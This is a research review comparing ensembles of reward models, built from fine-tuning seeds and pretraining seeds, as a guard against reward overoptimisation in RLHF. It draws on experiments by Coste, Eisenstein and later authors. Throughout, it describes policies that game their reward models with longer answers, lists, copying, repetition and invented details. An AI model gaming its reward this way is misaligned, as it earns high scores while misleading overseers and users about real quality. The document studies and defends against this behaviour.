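The instructions came from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for simulating RLHF. A fine-tuned language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts. The gold reward model scored both answers, and its scores determined which was labeled as preferred. This model was AlpacaFarm's own reward model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. It is about five times as large as the biggest reward models that Coste and colleagues trained on its labels and a thousand times as large as the smallest. The difference in size simulates the gap between human preferences and what a reward model can represent.

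All the reward models started from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Each size had one ensemble of five members, and every member trained for five passes through the data. The labels were either the gold model's own choices or the copy with a random 25% of them flipped. The policy was always a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Best-of-n drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. PPO ran for 3,000 steps, or 6,000 with the largest reward models, where the policy changed more slowly.

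Drawing fresh answers for every value of $n$ would waste most of them, so Coste and colleagues reused one pool of $N$ answers per prompt. They sorted the pool from the lowest to the highest reward-model score and computed the expected gold score of best-of-n as

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the gold score of the answer in place $i$. The fraction is the probability that answer $i$ has the highest score in a random subset of size $n$, which happens when the other $n-1$ answers all come from the $i-1$ places below it. For small $n$, the sum averages over many answers. When $n$ reaches $N$, only the top answer counts, so the estimate is noisiest at the far end of the curve, where overoptimisation would show.

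Coste and colleagues estimated the KL divergence for PPO as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, and their PPO plots run up to 150. If the formula covers whole answers, an estimate of 150 means a KL divergence of at most $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 nats, because an average cannot exceed the root mean square. Best-of-n reached 8.4 nats, so PPO may have moved the policy further, but not by as much as the two axes suggest.

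### Gains in best-of-n

With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three aggregation rules ended with a higher gold score than single reward models on average. The gain was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 answers, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

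These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward has no natural zero. The same improvement looks larger as a percentage when the single models happen to score close to zero. Win rates avoid this problem. Coste and colleagues compared the final answers prompt by prompt and counted how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single model's, so 50% would mean no advantage. The ensemble with the variance penalty won 57.2% of these comparisons with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones, so by this measure its advantage was almost the same in both cases.

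The win rates also help separate the benefit of averaging from the benefit of penalising disagreement. All figures below are for noisy labels.

| Method | Reward model size | Win rate of the mean | Win rate of the variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
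| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, averaging the members' rewards gave most of the improvement over a single model, and the variance penalty added another 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. At 44 million parameters, taking the minimum reward did about as well as the penalty, at 58.3%. In PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, and at the smallest size the mean was hardly better than a single model. So the members' disagreement was useful mainly in PPO, where the policy can keep moving toward responses that the reward model overrates.

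Coste and colleagues give standard deviations in win rate of about 1 point for best-of-n and 3 to 4 points for PPO. These measure how the ensemble's win rate varies with which of its own members it is compared against and, for PPO, with the seed of the PPO run. Each setting had only one set of five reward models, so the standard deviations don't measure how much the results would vary with a different set of five seeds.

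### Gains in PPO

Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. At every weight Coste and colleagues tried, both ensemble methods matched or beat the average single model, and their lead was largest at small weights.

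At the exact optimum of the penalised objective, a penalty weight of 0.01 hardly restricts the policy. One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability (before rescaling) by $e^{100}$, compared with about 148 at a weight of 0.2. PPO stops far short of this optimum, so the weak penalty presumably works by slowing the policy's changes during training. Either way, the policy had much more freedom with the ensemble than would have been safe with a single reward model.

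For the main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the KL weight that gave each method its best final gold score. With noisy labels, this was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for every other method. A developer without a gold model could not choose the weight this way. The comparison across all the weights avoids this problem and also favours the conservative rules.

The ensembles kept their advantage with 35% of labels flipped, with smaller training sets, and in PPO runs of 10,000 steps. Coste and colleagues interpret the long runs as a sign that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. Adding a fourth member to an ensemble of three improved results noticeably, but adding a fifth mostly made very little difference, roughly as the algebra of averaging predicts.

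The sample answers help show what a higher gold score means. On the question about Seattle's closest airport, the policies trained with the two conservative rules showed much less repetition, the most obvious symptom of exploitation, than the single-model policy did, but they still got simple facts wrong. One placed Seattle-Tacoma airport 43 miles away, and the other placed it "about 70 miles east of the city", when it is about 14 miles south. The policy trained on the mean named a different airport. Five small reward models with the same base probably cannot detect invented details like these.

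### Disagreement during training

Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the five members' scores during PPO, using reward models of 44 million parameters. With clean labels, the variance started low and almost tripled when the policy optimised the mean, but rose only a little with the variance penalty. With noisy labels, it started much higher. It grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy optimised the mean, but rose only about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 lowered the final variance slightly.

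The growth in variance when the policy optimises the members' mean score is the experiment's most direct evidence that seeds make a difference. If the members had been near-copies, optimising their mean could not have driven their scores apart. This growth would also be expected if the policy were finding answers that some members overrate and others do not. But part of it may come from scores spreading out as the policy improves. Variance grows with the square of the scale, so it triples when the typical gap between members widens by only about 73%.

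The flat curve under the variance penalty is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty rewarded the policy for keeping the variance low. The policy could do so by avoiding errors or by moving toward errors that all five members share. Since the gold score improved, the policy cannot have relied mainly on shared errors that would lower it.

With clean labels, the five members of the 44-million-parameter ensemble had slightly different validation losses (losses on preference pairs outside the training set). Best-of-n sampling did not overoptimise the member with the highest loss, but it did overoptimise others with lower losses. Coste and colleagues conclude that validation loss does not predict which reward model will be overoptimised.

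Five models are too few to establish that loss and safety are unrelated, but they show that a developer who kept the model with the lowest loss could have discarded the safest. This is a practical reason to use an ensemble even if its members share much of their error, because some seeds turn out worse than others and the usual test doesn't identify them in advance. The baseline for the gains above is the average of five single models, some of which failed and at least one of which did not, so an ensemble can beat it simply by protecting against a bad seed.

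### What the simulation cannot show

The simulation defines quality as what the gold model rewards. If the gold model overrates long or confident answers, the smaller models learn this from its labels, the policy exploits it, and the experiment records an improvement. The results therefore don't show errors that the gold model shares with the ensemble members, although these would still be errors for a human user, and the ensemble cannot detect them because its members share them. Such shared errors are plausible because language models can favour answers from their own model family, as Afrin and Shihab point out.

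The label noise probably made the task easier for ensembles than real disagreement among people would. When a random quarter of the labels is wrong, the better answer in each pair still has a three in four chance of being labelled as better. With enough data, a reward model would learn smaller gaps between answers but the same rankings. With limited data and five passes through it, each model partly memorises the wrong labels, and how much each wrong label affects the scores may well depend on the seed. Much of the resulting error would then differ between ensemble members. The higher starting variance with noisy labels fits this explanation.

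Human mistakes are often systematic, such as a preference for longer answers, but Coste and colleagues did not test this kind of error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human labels and found more overoptimisation that ensembles could not prevent.

The setting was also favourable because the training pairs consisted of answers from the same kind of fine-tuned model that later served as the policy. Best-of-n does not change that model, so even the highest-scoring of 12,500 answers came from a distribution like that of the reward models' training data. In practice, preference data often come from older or different models, so the reward model has to score less familiar answers from the start.

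With clean labels, best-of-n produced little overoptimisation for ensembles to prevent. Coste and colleagues used noisy labels when they reproduced Gao and colleagues' curves because overoptimisation was otherwise hard to observe within 12,500 answers. Much of the case for ensembles in best-of-n therefore depends on the artificial noise in the labels.

The experiment varies the output head and the data order together, so the results cannot show which produced the useful differences. Training five members with the same head and different data orders, and five more with different heads and the same data order, would separate the two effects using the same experimental setup. Coste and colleagues ask for repetitions on other datasets and with larger models, and for tests in which developers retrain the reward models on fresh human feedback as the policy changes.

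### Seed ensembles as a baseline in later studies

Later work has mostly used this method as a baseline. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained four reward models, differing only in seed, from each of three base models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 pairs. The policy, Alpaca-7B, was several times larger than the reward models, whereas in the original experiment the policy was about the same size as the largest reward models.

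In this harder setting, Dai and colleagues list ensembles among the methods that still overoptimised, under both the minimum and the variance penalty. Answers grew almost to the maximum length with the variance penalty, as they did with a single reward model, but stayed shorter with the minimum. If all four members had preferred longer answers to the same degree, neither rule would have countered it, so the members must have differed somewhat, or the penalty was too weak for the scale of their scores.

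Dai and colleagues also measured how the reward model's accuracy changed during policy training. They called an answer unsupported if it contained a token that was very unlikely under a model of the answers used to train the reward model. In three PPO runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76% of comparisons involving supported answers, but on only 58 to 62% of those involving unsupported ones, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Unsupported answers became more common as training continued.

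These results conflict less with the original ones than they first appear to, because Coste and colleagues also saw overoptimisation under both conservative rules when they used no KL penalty. The ensemble rewards Dai and colleagues define contain no KL term, and a small penalty might have improved their ensembles too. However, Dai and colleagues also repeated the test with a reward model of 1.1 billion parameters and data from AlpacaFarm, the source of the original experiment's prompts. Training on the ensemble minimum again led to overoptimisation, and earlier than in the main experiment. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset of 20,000 pairs, which made the reward model less accurate.

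In their one test without a gold reward model, they trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the original preference labels and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The policy trained on a single reward model won 50.8% of comparisons with the untrained policy after 79 steps, but only 46.8% after 158. Training on the minimum score from an ensemble gave 53.2% and 51.8%. This avoided most of the decline, but the policy was barely better than before training. Their own method, which lowers the estimated value of unsupported tokens, reached 57.5% and then 61.5%.

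A more recent comparison is closer in scale to the original experiment. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, fine-tuned five copies of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on AlpacaFarm preferences with different seeds and averaged their scores. The policy again had 1.4 billion parameters. The true reward came from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3, not the model that had supplied the original experiment's labels. This makes the test harder for an ensemble, because all five members share any error caused by differences between the training labels and the true reward.

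Liu and colleagues found that the ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the starting policy, and concluded that ensembles alone do not prevent reward hacking effectively. Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the reward model's scores. It achieved a better worst-case reward than the ensemble, but it optimises that quantity, so this result is weak evidence about ensembles. Their method improved the true reward over the starting policy by 5.4 of that policy's standard deviations, while an older method, which penalises distance from the starting policy, improved it by 8.3.

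The mean ignores disagreement, so this comparison does not test whether disagreement is useful. The mean also gave small reward models almost no advantage in the original PPO experiments, so the weak result that Liu and colleagues report is consistent with them. A variance penalty or the minimum might have done better. Both later papers also propose rival methods, and researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

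### Newer base models

No one appears to have published a repetition of the original experiment with current language models. Its models are very small by present standards, and the later baselines reach 2.7 billion parameters in simulation. Aouad and colleagues show that larger simulations are feasible. It is unknown whether five seeds of a much better pretrained model would disagree less, because they start with better features, or whether the remaining errors would be easier to exploit.

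*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses a newer model but does not repeat the full experiment. It trains ten output heads on a frozen copy of Gemma-2B-IT, with 20,480 trainable weights in total, and uses the RewardBench benchmark to check whether identically trained reward models disagree about the same answers. Because the base model is frozen, the ensemble's members cannot differ in the layers below the head, as they could with full fine-tuning.

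*RewardUQ* (2026) comes closest in its choice of models. It compares ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and on versions already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Its training sets include one of about 77,000 pairs and another of about 273,000, both larger than the original 46,000. But its calibration tests use the fixed answers in RewardBench, so they show how well uncertainty matches error before optimization starts to push a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates.

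## Experiments comparing fine-tuning seeds with pretraining seeds

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they all started from one pretrained model. Testing this requires several base models that differ only in their pretraining seed, but developers seldom pretrain the same language model twice. Eisenstein and colleagues did fifteen pretraining runs, so they could compare fine-tuning seeds with pretraining seeds directly.

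### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tuning runs

The experiments used T5, a family of Google language models that learn by filling in missing stretches of web text. Five T5 models were pretrained from scratch with different seeds at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each model was then fine-tuned with five different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Fine-tuning-seed and pretraining-seed ensembles both take their five members from these 25, so any difference between them is unlikely to come from better individual members.

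Changing the pretraining seed changed both the starting weights and the sample of text used for training. The text differed because no run completed a full pass through the web corpus. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effects of the weights and the text.

The experiments used three tasks. In TL;DR, the policy summarises Reddit posts, and the reward models are trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons. In Helpfulness, the policy writes a digital assistant's next reply. Half of the 44,000 comparisons in the Helpfulness dataset were used for the reward models and half for the policy. In XSum/NLI, the policy summarises a news article, and the reward model predicts whether the article supports the summary. The XSum/NLI reward models were trained on labels for single examples instead of comparisons.

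Two automatic evaluators replaced human judges. One was a reward model built on T5-XXL, which is larger than any ensemble member and matched 79.5% of the human labels on TL;DR. It was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share errors that come from the labels. The other was PaLM-2-Large, a general language model that was not trained on those data. It compared each answer with one from the starting policy eight times in each order, and the majority of the 16 comparisons determined the winner.

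### Underspecified rewards

On new answers similar to those in the training data, changing the seeds barely affected accuracy. The 25 largest reward models averaged 71.4% agreement with human labels on TL;DR comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points between models. On Helpfulness, they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points for any task or model size, so a developer who checked only validation accuracy would have seen little difference between the models.

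The reward models were much less alike when used to pick the best of many answers. Eisenstein and colleagues describe this as underspecification, meaning that training gives reliable results on data like the training data but variable results elsewhere. The table gives the share of prompts on which two reward models gave the same answer the highest score, out of 64 candidates for TL;DR or 32 for Helpfulness. Chance agreement would be 1.6% for TL;DR and 3.1% for Helpfulness.

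| Task | Size | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining | Overrating visible to models with the same pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 27% |
| TL;DR | 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 29% |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 47% |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | 54.8% | 31.8% | 36% |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 50.6% | 32.4% | 48% |
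| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 46.6% | 34.5% | 59% |

Two of the largest reward models that shared a base model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed still picked different summaries more than half the time. Reward models pretrained with different seeds disagreed more at every model size.

Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap in agreement between pairs of models that share pretraining and pairs that don't persists at larger scales, but it does shrink. From the smallest model size to the largest, it fell from 28.6 points to 17.1 on TL;DR and from 23.0 to 12.1 on Helpfulness. Most of the narrowing came from models with the same pretraining, which agreed less and less as they grew. Eisenstein and colleagues don't explain this trend, and three sizes are too few to project it to much larger models.

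### How much error a shared base model hides

Agreement on the top choice can overstate how much reward models differ, because two models may pick different answers that are almost equally good. Comparing their scores is more informative. When one of the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave those summaries an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35.

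Extending the earlier split of error helps interpret these numbers. Part of the shared error $c$ may belong to one particular pretraining run, so write

$$c = g + p, \qquad r = q + g + p + u$$

Here $g$ is the error common to reward models from every pretraining run, $p$ the error peculiar to one run, and $u$ the error due to the fine-tuning seed. A reward model that picks its favourite of 64 answers tends to pick one on which its own $p$ and $u$ are high. Reward models with the same base share $p$ but have their own $u$, which averages zero on that answer. Those with other bases share neither. On average, therefore,

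$$\text{own score} - \text{score from the same pretraining} = u$$
$$\text{own score} - \text{score from other pretrainings} = p + u$$

Dividing the first difference by the second gives the share of the overrating that scores from the other members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble could reveal. For the largest models on TL;DR, this is $0.25/0.53$, or 47%. The last column of the table gives this share for each task and model size. The percentages are calculated from the average scores in Eisenstein and colleagues' appendix.

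At the smallest size, sharing a base model hid about three quarters of the seed-related overrating on TL;DR and two thirds on Helpfulness. At the largest size, it hid about half on TL;DR and two fifths on Helpfulness. Gleave and Irving's suspicion was right, although fine-tuning seeds account for a substantial part of the variation in the larger models. The error $g$ cancels from both differences, so these figures leave out any overrating of the chosen answers common to all 25 models.

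### Results with best-of-n

The same algebra predicts how much each kind of ensemble should help. If the parts are independent, averaging five members leaves an error variance, apart from $g$, of

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{5} \quad \text{(fine-tuning seeds)}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathrm{Var}(u)}{5} \quad \text{(pretraining seeds)}$$

A fine-tuning-seed ensemble removes four fifths of $\mathrm{Var}(u)$, and a pretraining-seed ensemble removes four fifths of $\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathrm{Var}(u)$, so the ratio of the two reductions is $\mathrm{Var}(u)/(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathrm{Var}(u))$. If errors are normally distributed, selection inflates each part in proportion to its variance, so the visible share in the table estimates this ratio. If the gain in quality is roughly proportional to the variance removed, a fine-tuning-seed ensemble should achieve about that fraction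 of a pretraining-seed ensemble's improvement.

The next table gives the win rates against the starting policy, measured with T5-XXL, when the ensembles used the mean. The last column, also calculated from the printed results, compares the two ensembles' improvements in average T5-XXL reward over a single model.

| Task | Size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds | Fraction of the improvement from fine-tuning seeds |
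|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 21% |
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 23% |
| TL;DR, best of 64 | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 45% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 38% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% | 41% |
| Helpfulness, best of 32 | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 60% |

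All six fractions are within seven percentage points of the visible shares. This is a fairly strong check because T5-XXL wasn't used to calculate those shares, but the improvements are small and the appendix gives no error bars for them. The close match suggests that ordinary averaging explains most of the ensembles' improvement in best-of-n.

Penalising disagreement between ensemble members added little to averaging their rewards and sometimes made the results worse. At the largest size, subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean lowered the T5-XXL reward of the fine-tuning-seed ensemble from 0.70 to 0.64 on TL;DR and from 0.88 to 0.84 on Helpfulness. Taking the minimum lowered it further on both tasks, to 0.814 on Helpfulness, where a single model scored 0.811. These conservative rules did slightly better than the mean with small reward models on TL;DR, where Eisenstein and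 colleagues suspect that high variance is a bigger problem.

A single larger reward model was often a better choice than an ensemble of smaller ones. On TL;DR, one 3-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuning-seed ensemble of 770-million-parameter models by almost four points. It also matched the pretraining-seed ensemble, even though running five smaller models takes more compute. On Helpfulness, the larger model matched the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and did worse than the pretraining-seed ensemble.

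PaLM-2 judged only the ensembles of the largest models, because its evaluations were expensive. It preferred both pretraining-seed and fine-tuning-seed ensembles to single models on both tasks. Pretraining-seed ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning-seed ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant.

### Results with reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for 20,000 steps at each strength of the KL penalty. On TL;DR, they sampled five new summaries per post every 2,000 steps and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings diverged as training went on, especially under weak penalties, and they diverged more between reward models with different pretraining. Training thus moved the policy toward summaries on which the reward models disagreed.

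The results depended heavily on reward-model size. This table gives the average T5-XXL reward at the weakest penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues tried at every size, which was 0.01 for TL;DR and 0.025 for Helpfulness. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' rewards.

| Task | Size | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
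| TL;DR | 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| TL;DR | 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |
| Helpfulness | 220 million | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Helpfulness | 770 million | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Helpfulness | 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |

Pretraining seeds had a very large advantage with the smallest models on Helpfulness and almost none with the largest on TL;DR. At two stronger penalties on TL;DR (0.03 and 0.1), the largest fine-tuning-seed ensemble scored about 0.1 higher than its pretraining-seed counterpart. These comparisons need care because policies trained with the same penalty can end up at different distances from the starting policy. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence for ensembles that used the median, pretraining seeds consistently did better.

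Ensembles made with different fine-tuning seeds sometimes did no better than a single model. With the smallest reward models on TL;DR and a penalty of 0.03, taking the mean of such an ensemble gave a reward of −0.456, compared with −0.458 for a single model. Taking the median gave −0.509, and the median was also worse than the single model at a penalty of 0.01. Under the strongest penalties, all the methods gave nearly the same reward, presumably because the policies had changed too little to exploit the reward models.

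Weakening the penalty also shows where overoptimisation began. With the 770-million-parameter models on TL;DR, reducing it from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the T5-XXL reward from 1.51 to 1.43 for single models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble. For pretraining seeds, the reward rose from 1.85 to 2.04. With the smallest models, the same change lowered the reward for every method, including the pretraining-seed ensemble, which fell from −0.34 to −0.82.

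Subtracting the standard deviation had mixed effects. It prevented the decline of the 770-million-parameter fine-tuning-seed ensemble, whose reward rose from 1.53 to 1.58 but ended close to the mean's result. With the smallest models on Helpfulness, it raised the reward of fine-tuning seeds from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered that of pretraining seeds from 1.22 to 0.64. More disagreement among members evidently doesn't make penalizing it more useful.

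Evaluation with PaLM-2 showed more overoptimisation than evaluation with T5-XXL. With the largest reward models, T5-XXL rewards for both kinds of ensemble kept rising as the penalty weakened, while PaLM-2 win rates in reinforcement learning could fall as the policy moved further from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator trained on the same preference data, such as T5-XXL, can overestimate a policy's quality. The near tie between the two largest ensembles on TL;DR is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it was measured with T5-XXL.

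### Five exploits that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the policies' outputs and identified five patterns that distinguished them from both the starting policy's outputs and the preference data. They used reward models with 770 million parameters and compared policies trained on single ensemble members with one trained on the mean reward from a pretraining-seed ensemble.

On Helpfulness, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists after training on the ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of answers were lists, with no noticeable difference between preferred and rejected ones. On TL;DR, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest string of characters they shared with the post. On XSum/NLI, the summaries quickly became shorter, and fewer of them contained numbers.

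These habits do not all have the same origin. On TL;DR, people slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying; the reward models learned this preference, and the policy greatly exaggerated it. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so counting them in the data would not have revealed the problem. On XSum/NLI, the reward models may not have been wrong, because a short summary without figures is less likely to contradict its source. The problem there was rewarding consistency alone, which no ensemble trained on the same labels could correct, however different its members were.

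The evidence that all members shared the exploits is also less clear-cut for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues report that about 50% of outputs were lists for the policies trained on three of the five individual members and for the policy trained on the ensemble. Combining the members' scores with a more conservative rule than the mean might therefore have reduced the use of lists.

Their explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move the policy far from that boundary, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore an answer's distance from the training data, such as applying dropout while scoring.

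A linear example shows why even visible disagreement may fail to stop an exploit. Suppose the members give an answer of length $L$ an average score of $aL$, with a standard deviation of $bL$ between them. Their disagreement grows with length, but the mean minus one standard deviation is $(a-b)L$, which still rises without limit whenever $a$ exceeds $b$. With a variance penalty, the score becomes $aL - \lambda b^2L^2$, which peaks at $L = a/(2\lambda b^2)$ and then falls. If $b$ is small, that peak may come long after the answers have become useless. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, answers did grow almost to the maximum length under a variance penalty.

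Later studies of reward models have found similar preferences in other datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favoured the more structured answer in 89.5% of comparisons and the more verbose one in 60.1%. It traces such preferences to the training data. Across the biases it examined, the models' preferences differed from the human majority's 39.4% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise attributes the preference for longer answers to preference data in which the chosen answers are disproportionately long.

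The direction of the length bias has since become less predictable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant bias in every reward model it tested. An older DeBERTa-based model preferred verbose answers, whereas several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised them. Changing the training data can evidently reverse a bias that models trained on the same data tend to share. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, two earlier methods for weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

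Models from different families differ by much more than a pretraining seed, but mixing them does not necessarily remove shared exploits either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families judged a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems, and the policy's reward was the average log-probability they gave the word "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. This is only indirect evidence about reward-model ensembles, because one of the four judges was the policy itself, none was a trained reward model, and the experiment averaged their judgements without penalising disagreement.

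### Why the conclusion differs from that of the simulation

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles could prevent overoptimisation, with the help of a small KL penalty in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues were more negative. The two studies differ less on best-of-n. Ensembles improved on single models in both, and neither the conservative ensembles in the simulation nor any ensemble in the T5 experiments showed a decline. However, the T5 experiments used at most 64 samples, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, compared with 8.4 in the simulation. The studies conflict mainly on reinforcement learning, and several differences in design could have caused this.

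Systematic preferences in the human labels cannot be the only source of the errors that ensemble members share, though they are the most obvious one. T5-XXL learned from the same labels as the ensembles and probably shares many of their biases, yet its scores still fell when policies optimised the smaller fine-tuning-seed ensembles. Dai and colleagues also saw ensembles fail with simulated labels.

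Memorisation of noisy labels may also matter. In the simulation, it probably made more of the error vary with the fine-tuning seed, but Eisenstein and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data, which should limit memorisation. Nobody has measured this effect, because the simulation had no separately pretrained models for comparison.

The choice of evaluator has a clearer effect. In the T5 experiments, T5-XXL and PaLM-2 evaluated the same policies. PaLM-2, unlike T5-XXL, had not been trained on the labels, and it detected more overoptimisation. In the simulation, the gold model supplied the labels and also evaluated the policies, so an independent evaluator might have detected more there too. But the evaluator's independence cannot explain the declines that T5-XXL detected.

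Those declines may be due more to how hard the policies were optimised. Coste and colleagues usually ran PPO for 3,000 steps, with a learning rate that fell from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. Eisenstein and colleagues ran it for 20,000 steps, nearly seven times as many, and after a warm-up their learning rate was a constant $5 \times 10^{-6}$, at least five times as high. They also object to reading the trade-off between reward and KL from a single run, as the simulation did, because a policy in the middle of training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its KL from the initial policy. A policy trained for less time will also have found fewer ways to exploit the reward model.

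This explanation fits the pattern of failures, but it has limits. Coste and colleagues' conservative ensembles kept their advantage in runs of 10,000 steps. Learning rates don't transfer directly between networks. Neither do penalty weights, since a weight of 0.01 restrains a policy less when the rewards are on a larger scale.

The simulation also used a different model family, Pythia, which reads and writes text in one continuous sequence, while T5 has separate parts for reading the input and writing the output. No experiment has isolated the effect of this difference. The difference in size makes the conflict harder to explain. In the T5 experiments, fine-tuning seeds worked best with the largest reward models and worst with the smallest, but the simulation found clear benefits with reward models of 7 and 44 million parameters, far below the smallest T5 size.

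In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also started further from the reward models' training data than it did in the simulation, because the Helpfulness preferences were about answers from a 52-billion-parameter model, while the policy was a small version of PaLM-2. It then ran for longer. These differences, together with the independent judge, seem the most plausible explanation for the more negative result, though only an experiment that changes one of these conditions at a time could confirm it.

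### Later evidence on pretraining seeds

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with newer reward models. A partial repetition would take fairly little compute, since Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained T5 models. Afrin and Shihab studied reward models from several families, but both of their two-member panels contained only DeBERTa models, so they could not compare single-family panels with mixed ones.

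The closest later experiment on seeds used tiny language models rather than reward models. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) trained 278 of them on statements about the relative positions of 5,175 cities, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. It then fine-tuned each model on a new geometric task, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, and tested it on problems that combined cities from both groups. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, and their median accuracy was 89% on problems like those used in fine-tuning, but accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 7% to 50%.

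The comparison of the two sources of randomness used seven of the pretrained models, each fine-tuned 14 times with the data in a different order. For most of them, data order affected the results much less than the pretraining seed did. Only models of middling quality varied a lot between fine-tuning runs. The seven included some of the best and the worst models, which makes the pretraining seed look more important than it would in a random selection. The fine-tuning runs also varied only the data order and had no randomly initialized output head.

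To test the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal features of a good one. After fine-tuning, the accuracy of both on mixed problems rose to about 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead did not improve accuracy. A plausible explanation for the pretraining error $p$ is therefore that each pretraining run learns its own way of representing the same facts, which fine-tuning then builds on. Copying features also improved generalisation in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, but only when the features came from the deep layers.

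Reward models trained on the same preference data can still differ because of their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma base with identical data and settings. They used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every word in the vocabulary as a response. The Llama model ranked words about individual achievement relatively higher, and the Gemma model did the same for words about relationships. On one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. On another, about 100,000 pairs were enough to reduce it substantially, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that many pairs. Llama and Gemma differ in far more than their random seeds, so this gap is probably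 larger than any that separate pretraining runs of one recipe would produce.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related bias that could directly affect policy training. Reward models ranked their own base model's outputs somewhat higher than other reward models did, even when the comparison accounted for the preference data. The members of a fine-tuning-seed ensemble would presumably share this bias.

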